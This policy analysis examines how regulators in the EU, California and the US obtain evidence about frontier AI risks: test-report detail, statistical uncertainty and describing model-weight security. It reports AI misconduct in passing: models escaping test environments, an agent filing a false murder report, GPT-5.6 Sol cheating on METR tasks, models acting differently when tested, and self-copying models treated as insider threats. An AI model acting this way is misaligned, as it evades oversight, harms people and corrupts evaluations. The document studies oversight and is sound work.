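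Californian officials may still learn of some risks from internal use before the EU's AI Office does. The EU Code requires a Model Report when a model goes on the market, whereas California requires regular summaries of internal-use assessments whether or not the developer releases the model. The Code also obliges signatories to assess risks throughout a model's development, and the Model Report must include a high-level account of the developer's plans for the next six months. That gives the AI Office some warning, but it does not replace information about a model the developer is already using internally.

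### What industry objected to

While the Code was still in draft, Google urged the US government to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements" of the kind the EU was considering. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported the remark in March 2025, when companies were submitting comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan. At about the same time, business groups including the Chamber of Commerce complained that the EU and others were making AI more onerous and costly to develop and deploy.

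The final Code contains several provisions that reduce the burden, including the principle of proportionate detail, though it is unclear whether the drafters added them in response to these complaints. Small and medium-sized companies may shorten their Model Reports to suit their capacity. Developers can refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, and can cover several related models in one document. For the most commercially sensitive subjects, such as the model's architecture and future plans, they need to give only a "high-level description". The AI Act also requires the AI Office to treat what it receives as confidential.

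Google's objection is strongest where the Code requires information about more than the model being released. The Model Report must inform the AI Office about developments that materially change the risk landscape. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of making models more capable, and new architectures that greatly improve efficiency. A rival would value this information more than almost anything in the test results. The case against disclosing how a test was run and scored is much weaker, because a regulator cannot interpret the score without that information. Google signed the Code despite its earlier misgivings.

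### The power to demand more

Two articles of the AI Act, explained in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, let the Commission go beyond what a developer has chosen to write. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and any further information it needs to check whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information proves insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

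The EU can therefore begin with a checkable report on every model and ask for raw records or direct access only where it has doubts. This seems a better use of officials' time than collecting every record from every developer, and it leaves the EU holding fewer sensitive files. But it works only if officials notice what is missing from a report. Omissions are easier to see when the Code specifies the report's contents, as it does for elicitation and scoring.

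These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Earlier that year Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that from that August information requests "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th.

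Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they would prevent people or AI systems from stealing them. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored how models were used after release. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright.

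She did not say who received the safety and security requests, except that they included developers of the most advanced models. Some developers received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Informal contact can evidently replace a formal demand, but it makes it even harder for outsiders to find out what a developer has disclosed.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found misleading given the amount of information requested. The title also matters legally. Under the AI Act's separate procedure for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request, but they risk a fine for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq. Euractiv reports that developers of general-purpose models do have to reply. If a developer does not, the Commission can send a second request and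 then fine it for failing to respond. Fines for breaching the Act itself can reach 3 percent of annual turnover.

Public accounts of the requests give their topics but not the level of detail that the Commission demanded. A question about physical protection could call for a paragraph or for floor plans. Nor are the answers public. In early October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the rules had already made providers hand over information, but he declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

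### OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing phase

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' intrusions before making them public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's publication had not verified this independently.

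If the report is right, both companies came forward early but still did not give the AI Office enough information. That would show why a regulator needs more than voluntary disclosure, even when companies cooperate. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The most useful details about such an environment are how it connects to other systems and how the developer has tested it.

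She was speaking that day to a special session of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission said the agenda included loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor what models do.

The Commission's power to require answers about testing is disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, argued that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Constantin reports that some lawyers point to the Act's exemption for research. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

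The Code partly supports the Commission's argument, since signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks during development, before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the argument depends on the Act itself. Under a narrow reading of the Act, the regulator would get detailed reports on finished models but have little right to information about the tests in which the 2026 intrusions happened.

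The AI Office may also lack the staff to use what it receives. The New Indian Express puts its staff at around 125, while Agence Europe had earlier reported 140, including 40 working on AI safety. Benifei thought these numbers were nowhere near enough. A few dozen specialists can read the Model Reports of a handful of developers, but probably not thousands of raw transcripts from each. Getting direct access to models has also been difficult. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official conceded that the same could happen again.

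### Federal promises and instructions

In the United States, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear federal duty to disclose it. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September 2026, describes the duties that do apply. Publicly listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. Each of these duties depends on a particular kind of harm or deception, which a dangerous test result may not involve.

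On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI agreed on a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the audit results. An audit might produce detailed evidence, but the accord does not guarantee that the government will see it.

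A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 10 October it told companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company had taken more than two months to inform the police.

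In a statement to Axios, relayed by UA.News, the task force described reporting as a national security duty and not a voluntary step. The coverage mentions no statute behind the duty and no specific penalty for ignoring it. Clayton's remarks a week later suggest that no legal obligation exists yet. In an interview on 17 October, he cited the visa applications submitted by Anthropic's agents as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's statement is best understood as strong political pressure. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply, but they have no standard for what to write.

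The force has until the start of February 2027, 120 days from its creation, to make recommendations. Clayton wants a timely and comprehensive process for reporting incidents. His colleague Scott Kupor said the force is also looking at ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. He suggested auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

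### Bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would give reporting a stronger legal basis. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would decide which models the duty covers based on their capabilities, not the computing power used to train them. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

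Moran's bill would cover several events that SB 53 misses. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. They would file a first report quickly and add information as it became available. This would address the main weakness of California's short statement by giving the regulator an early warning and, later, a proper explanation.

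The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, covers incidents and would also require transparency and independent evaluation, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same month, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Anthropic's draft bill would go beyond disclosure and let the government block a dangerous model, a decision officials would need better evidence than a summary to defend.

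A federal reporting duty could also replace part of California's. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reports if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Moran's bill might qualify, but the White House's October statement almost certainly would not, because it sets no known standard for what a report must contain.

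## Test results: how much detail a regulator needs to judge them

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to explain how it ran a test, while California's SB 53 lets it publish the result in a sentence. The difference matters most when a developer claims that a model is not dangerous. A single genuine success shows that a model can do something, so an official who reads that a model broke into a simulated company network has reason to worry even without knowing much about the test. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do something. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used an early version, left its safeguards on, stopped after a few attempts or given it poor tools. An official needs a description of the test to judge which explanation is right.

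### What each level of detail lets a regulator conclude

| Level | What the regulator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Someone accepts responsibility for the claim that the test took place | What the test found, and whether it could have found a danger |
| Summary | What the developer believes the test showed | Whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test |
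| Checkable report | Whether the conclusion follows from the results, and how uncertain they are | Whether the developer followed its stated method and scored the attempts correctly |
| Raw records | Whether the scores match what the model did, and why it failed or succeeded | Whether the developer left out any attempts, and how the model would do on a different test |
| Direct access | How the model does on a test that the regulator chooses | What the regulator's own testers did not think to try |

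An attestation has some value because a regulator can hold its signer responsible if it is false, but it gives officials no findings to question. A summary states findings they can compare with other evidence, such as an outside evaluator's results.

A checkable report need only be a few pages longer than a summary, and it gives an expert most of the information they would ask for. But it can still mislead if the developer misunderstood its own test. Suppose a grading program marked correct answers wrong because the model gave them in a different unit, and nobody at the company noticed. An expert who read only a careful description of the method could accept the low score, but someone who read twenty of the rejected answers would probably spot the mistake.

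### What makes a test report checkable

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but do not fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that test models, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

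Two later guides apply to a wider range of subjects. One is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group that brings together nine countries and the EU. The other is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department. The three documents differ in emphasis, but between them they support the following list:

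- The threat tested: who the imagined attacker is, what they are trying to do, and why the test bears on it. A sample text in STREAM describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree.
- The model version: exactly which version the developer tested, whether it later released the same one and, if not, how much the two differ in ability.
- The safeguards: whether they were on or off, and how many questions the model refused. A model that refuses to answer and a model that does not know the answer can get the same low score.
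- The elicitation effort: the instructions, software tools and computing budget the model received, any extra training, and how the testers arrived at this set-up.
- The number of questions and attempts, with a range of uncertainty around the score.
- The scoring rule: who or what graded the answers, how often graders agreed, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
- The human baseline: how people did on the same test, what their qualifications were, and how much time and help they had.
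- The result that would have caused alarm, and whether the developer decided on it before the test.

Elicitation and scoring can change a result a lot. In another of STREAM's sample texts, an imaginary model averages 47.3 percent over five runs. It scores 63.7 percent when it has extra software and a larger computing budget and only the best of five answers counts. A developer could truthfully put either number in a summary. The average describes what an ordinary user would get, but a patient attacker can try several times and keep the best answer.

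The alarm threshold limits how far a developer can reinterpret a disappointing result. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60 percent on such an easy test very probably lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, so the developer needs a harder test. The developer registers this interpretation in advance with an outside body. Without the threshold, an official might find a score of 65 percent reassuring because it is far from perfect.

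Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their instructions until the model does well on certain questions and then report its score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the adjustments. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises testers to adjust their instructions using one set of questions and report results only from another. A developer can say in one sentence whether it did this.

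STREAM includes a few things that a technical reader might not think to ask for, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether its members disagreed about them. Both take little effort to report and would show a regulator where to look more closely. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can still meet the standard by showing it to an outside body and including that body's statement in the report.

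STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer can follow it fully and still run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to give readers the information they need to find a test's flaws, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

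| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Assuming a forty-hour week, the model's horizon is either about a day and a half of work or almost seven weeks. The middle estimate, which leaves out the cheating, has an interval from less than two working days to more than five working years. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

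METR's standard method counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, because the model has not done the task. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, in which case the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at ordinary software work, though an official worried about cyberattacks might be alarmed by its ability to find and exploit faults.

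METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not allow fully automated AI research. A regulator who received only the standard method's figure, a time horizon of 11.3 hours, would not have known how uncertain it was or that METR's conclusion rested on other evidence. METR's account fills less than two pages. The regulator would also need the raw records of the attempts to decide which treatment of cheating fits best.

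Such a report should also include the wording of the tasks, because METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats. It should describe the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which ISED wants evaluators to disclose. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

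### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the exercise has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

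This is a 30 percent success rate, but ten attempts are too few to measure a rate well. AISI reported no interval, though any reader can calculate one because AISI gave the number of attempts. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would finish three or more times in ten only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would finish three or fewer times about as rarely.

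The difference between those limits matters in practice. An attacker who can try five times succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)^5

where p is the success rate for one attempt. At 7 percent this comes to about 30 percent, and at 65 percent to more than 99 percent. An official deciding whether the model can carry out such an attack at all already has the answer, since it did so three times. An official who wants to know how reliably it can do so needs more attempts.

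The interval covers only chance variation in this one exercise. AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so many real networks would be harder to attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The token budget and the lack of defenders matter at least as much as the interval for interpreting the result, and AISI covered both in a few sentences.

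A report that gives an interval still needs to state what the interval refers to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. The interval here applies to repeated attempts on the same simulated network. Success rates on other networks could vary much more.

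AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of one model, even without a new release. This exercise alone is weak evidence of a difference, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, the average of the two results, they would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If a report named only "Claude Mythos Preview", a regulator could not tell which results applied to the version in use.

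### No successes in thirty attempts

Developers who want to show that a model is safe usually report failures. Suppose that a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 30 attempts. The summary "the model was unable to complete the task" is accurate, and many readers would take it to mean that the success rate is zero. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set the probability of 30 failures in a row at 5 percent:

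(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The true rate could be almost 10 percent. A stricter calculation, using a two-sided interval like the one for AISI's exercise, puts the limit at nearly 12 percent. At a rate of 9.5 percent, someone who tried ten times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (one-sided 95% limit) |
|---|---|
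| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A developer can easily run 300 attempts on short questions. For an exercise as long as AISI's, 300 attempts at the full budget would use 30 billion tokens, which is often too much for a regulator to require. It may be better to test an easier version of the task. If a model consistently fails at something much simpler than building a weapon, the developer has a stronger argument than a few more failures at the hard task would provide. This works only if the report explains why the easier task is a necessary step in the harder one.

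The calculation also assumes that the test worked. If a software fault stopped the model every time, 300 failures are no better evidence than one. A failure can also mislead if readers don't know where the model got stuck. In AISI's first test on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the computers that control industrial equipment, the early version of Mythos Preview did not complete the exercise. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A table of scores without this explanation would have suggested that it was.

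### What developers have reported so far

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. For each biological or chemical test, they judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, so the totals differ.

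| Report | Criteria at least partly met in its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Quality also varied within reports. For another of o3's tests, OpenAI met only 8 of 22 criteria. Across all three reports, Reed and colleagues found 16 of 23 criteria that at least one developer had partly or fully met. A developer could therefore improve its reports a good deal by copying its competitors, which evidently published the information without great harm.

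No developer met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests, a full account of its elicitation, or the concrete results that would have changed its conclusion. The last two are among the most important to a regulator. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers. That explains why developers would omit the details from a public report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

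The study also shows how missing details affected how readers could interpret particular results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

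For o3, OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier version may have been unable to measure the difference. Outsiders could identify this likely problem because OpenAI had stated, in one line, which format it used.

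Anthropic described one private test of Claude Opus 4 as 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions required facts that anyone can look up or planning and judgement. Anthropic could have made this clear by including one example question with the sensitive parts removed.

These scores warrant some caution. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before the standard existed. The judgements were partly subjective, although the researchers asked the companies to comment on them. The reports also date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of reports from 2026, so it is unclear whether SB 53 and the EU's Code have improved reporting.

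More reporting formats have appeared since. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes that developers report the benchmark, the score, the measure, the instructions given to the model and the languages tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers results from many developers in a catalogue with fixed fields. SecureBio, which also assesses models for developers before release, follows principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In January 2026 NIST issued a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary, with a section on reporting results. Regulators could borrow from any of these formats, but they would have to choose among them or accept several.

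### The case against asking for more

Schuett and colleagues' point that specific rules quickly become outdated also applies to the contents of a report. None of STREAM's 28 criteria, for example, deals with cheating, yet less than a year after STREAM was published, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating was treated. The International Network's July 2026 guide covers cheating, as well as models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which STREAM's criteria also leave out.

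A fixed template can also encourage developers to fill in every field with little thought, or to choose tests that look good in the required format. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation, and says that templates must stay flexible. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking concrete questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independent reviewed the answers, rather than just how the developer wrote its test. This makes vague answers harder to give, but it does not stop a developer from choosing a convenient test.

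Both objections are stronger against rules that name particular benchmarks than against rules that name the elements of a report. A biology benchmark may be useless within a year because every new model does well on it, but a reader will still need to know which version of the model the developer tested and with how many attempts. A regulator could put these elements in the rule and the recommended tests in guidance that it can revise quickly. To catch new problems such as cheating, the rule could also require developers to report anything else that would materially change how an expert interprets the result.

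The third objection is that a small agency may not be able to read what it receives. This depends heavily on the level of detail, as a rough calculation with invented but plausible figures shows. Suppose that ten developers each release four major models a year, run twelve important tests on each model, and write three pages about each test:

10 × 4 × 12 × 3 = 1,440 pages a year

A specialist who reads five pages an hour would need 288 hours, or about seven weeks. Even if questions to the developers tripled the time, one person could finish in less than half a year. But if each test had 100 questions and the developer asked each one ten times, the 480 tests would produce 480,000 transcripts, far more than a small agency could read. Software can search them, but the International Network advises evaluators to check such software against human judgement, which also takes staff time.

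Checkable reports need not burden developers much either. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. A developer that has tested carefully already has most of the information the criteria require. If a developer would struggle to find out which version it tested, a regulator should know about that problem. Some items are expensive, such as recruiting experts for a human baseline, and STREAM lets developers explain why they left one out.

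### Asking only when a summary raises doubt

Regulators could collect summaries and ask for more detail only when something looks wrong, which would save both sides a lot of paperwork. The EU can do this because Article 91 lets it demand documents. This approach would also suit results that a developer already treats as dangerous, since the regulator could then focus on the developer's response.

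The weakness of this approach is that a misleading summary often raises no doubt. An official who read that o3 scored the same as o1, that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, or that a model failed at a task every time would have little reason to ask for more. The reason to doubt each result is a detail that a summary can leave out: the answer format, how cheating was treated, or the number of attempts. Follow-up questions work much better when officials start with a report they can check, because they can then ask for specific records, such as the attempts that METR marked as cheating.

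Asking for more detail later also takes time, and customers may already be using the model. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have given companies 30 days to answer questions. That delay may be acceptable for a model with modest abilities, and ISED thinks disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk. The delay is harder to accept when a developer's safety claim depends on one or two tests.

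A regulator who relies on follow-up requests needs the power to demand test records and a rule that makes developers keep them. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, the test code and all the settings, because otherwise nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the results later. SB 53 doesn't give California's officials the power to demand these records, so the published summary may be all the evidence they get.

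## Cybersecurity and physical protection: describing defences without exposing them

A developer can describe a biology test in some detail without helping an attacker much, as long as it leaves out the dangerous answers. Security reports are harder to write safely because they describe a particular place that someone may want to break into. A list of unrepaired weaknesses is among the most useful things an official can read, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

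RAND (2024), the report on model weights that METR wanted the Commerce Department to use, lists 38 ways to steal them. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins, and strong protection against one kind of attack does not protect against the others. An official therefore needs to know that the developer has covered all the likely routes. A complete list of protections would provide that information, but a thief, who needs only one unprotected route, could use the same list to find it.

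RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". But it argues that policymakers need to understand how much security a company's measures actually provide, because the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

### Four kinds of content

A security report can contain four kinds of information, which differ a good deal in what they offer an attacker.

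| Content | Example | What a regulator gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "We aim to withstand organised criminals and dishonest employees." | A standard for judging the defences | Little, except a hint about who might succeed |
| Controls in place | "Two people must approve any export of weights." | Whether the design covers the likely routes | Routes to avoid, and targets if the text names people, places or products |
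| Evidence that the controls work | "An outside team tried for eight weeks to copy the weights and failed." | Whether the defences hold in practice | Little from the result, but a lot from the team's methods |
| Known weaknesses | "The backup system accepts old passwords." | What could go wrong now, and how quickly the developer is repairing it | A way in, until the developer repairs it |

Goals and evidence are the most useful details for a regulator because they are informative about security but give a thief little to use. A list of controls is weaker support for a claim of safety than it appears. RAND points out that organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, still suffered severe breaches, though an official who read their lists of controls beforehand might well have been satisfied.

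A developer's statement that it has had no breaches is also weak evidence. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into networks and stay there go unnoticed for years, so a developer could truthfully report that it knew of no theft while someone was copying its files.

Known weaknesses are the hardest details to report safely, but most become less dangerous to disclose with time. Once a developer has repaired a flaw, a description of it mainly helps officials see what kinds of mistakes the company makes. A regulator can therefore ask for a full account of repaired weaknesses and, for those still open, only their number, severity and planned repair dates. This approach does not work for a weakness that nobody can repair quickly, such as a building that is hard to guard.

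### Stating a goal without a blueprint

RAND interviewed 32 security and AI experts, then defined five security levels by the attackers a system at each level can probably stop. It also listed the minimum measures it thought each level would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft design for the highest level, and the last example in the table comes from that design.

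| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically | The developer keeps weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
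| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the store |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The network has no connection to the outside |

A developer that writes "we aim for SL3" tells officials which attackers it aims to stop and which it does not expect to stop, while revealing almost nothing about how it protects its weights. The statement might encourage state intelligence services, but they probably already know that few companies could resist them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* treats the highest level as something the United States has yet to achieve, and Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The attackers they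 plan for have resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The levels are less exact than they seem because RAND defines each one by what a system can "likely" stop, without giving a probability. If a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping each attack, criminals who make ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer and a regulator could both call that system "likely" to stop criminals but disagree about whether it is safe enough.

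A goal also does not show that the developer has reached it. RAND says that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. Its experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about the strongest. A developer's claim to meet SL3 is therefore only an attestation if nothing supports it, and even experts might struggle to check a claim to meet SL5.

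The "Security Goal" in the EU's Code of Practice works in a similar way. It must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The Code does not prescribe a security level, and developers can strengthen their protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. The Code does not require them to protect a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

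This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets a developer pass by setting an easy goal. A developer that aims only to keep out amateurs can meet its goal with modest defences. The AI Office therefore has to judge the goal against the model's test results. A model that could help someone attack a power grid needs protection from more capable thieves than one that could not. Officials could also compare developers more easily if they all stated their goals in the same terms, such as RAND's security levels.

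A goal should also specify what the developer is protecting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind AI systems, which can leak in a brief conversation or from a screen that a visitor sees. A developer might guard its weights well and still lose the methods a rival needs to build a similar model.

A security goal that mentions only human attackers now looks incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically against it. In 2026 developers' own models got out of test environments, and in its August requests the European Commission asked about theft by AI systems as well as by people.

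### Should good security survive disclosure?

Developers have little to fear from describing their defences, according to an old argument. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. Security engineers have since applied the idea much more widely. Employees, suppliers and former staff know how a company's defences work, so a design that depends on nobody finding out is already at risk. RAND gives similar advice for SL3, where defenders must assume that the attacker may be an insider or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

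Some protections for model weights pass this test easily. The weights of frontier models can take up terabytes of storage, so a developer can slow down a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the store. If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and the hardware lets out a million bits a second, copying them takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 93 days

A thief who learns the data transfer limit from a leaked report would still need three months to copy the data out, which gives the developer time to notice. An official can check the arithmetic and then ask whether anyone has tested the limit. The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the report also has to cover physical access.

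Thiergart and colleagues have published a draft that describes in detail how such defences fit together, including isolated areas for the weights, a cap on outgoing data, rules that require two people for critical operations, and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. It also names weaknesses that affect the whole industry. For example, makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions, though those thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The involvement of these staff suggests that experienced defenders see little danger in publishing a general design.

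But Kerckhoffs's principle covers encryption methods and keys much better than buildings and people, because he had in mind a secret that is small and easy to replace. If a key leaks, a company can issue a new one the same day. It cannot change a building's floor plan that quickly, and it can hardly replace every employee on an access list after a criminal learns their names.

Publishing the location of an unrepaired flaw makes theft more likely until someone fixes it, even though a secure system would not have the flaw. A few defences also work only because attackers do not know about them. For example, RAND recommends honeypots for SL3. These are decoys that look valuable and alert the defenders when someone touches them, so a report that listed them would make them useless.

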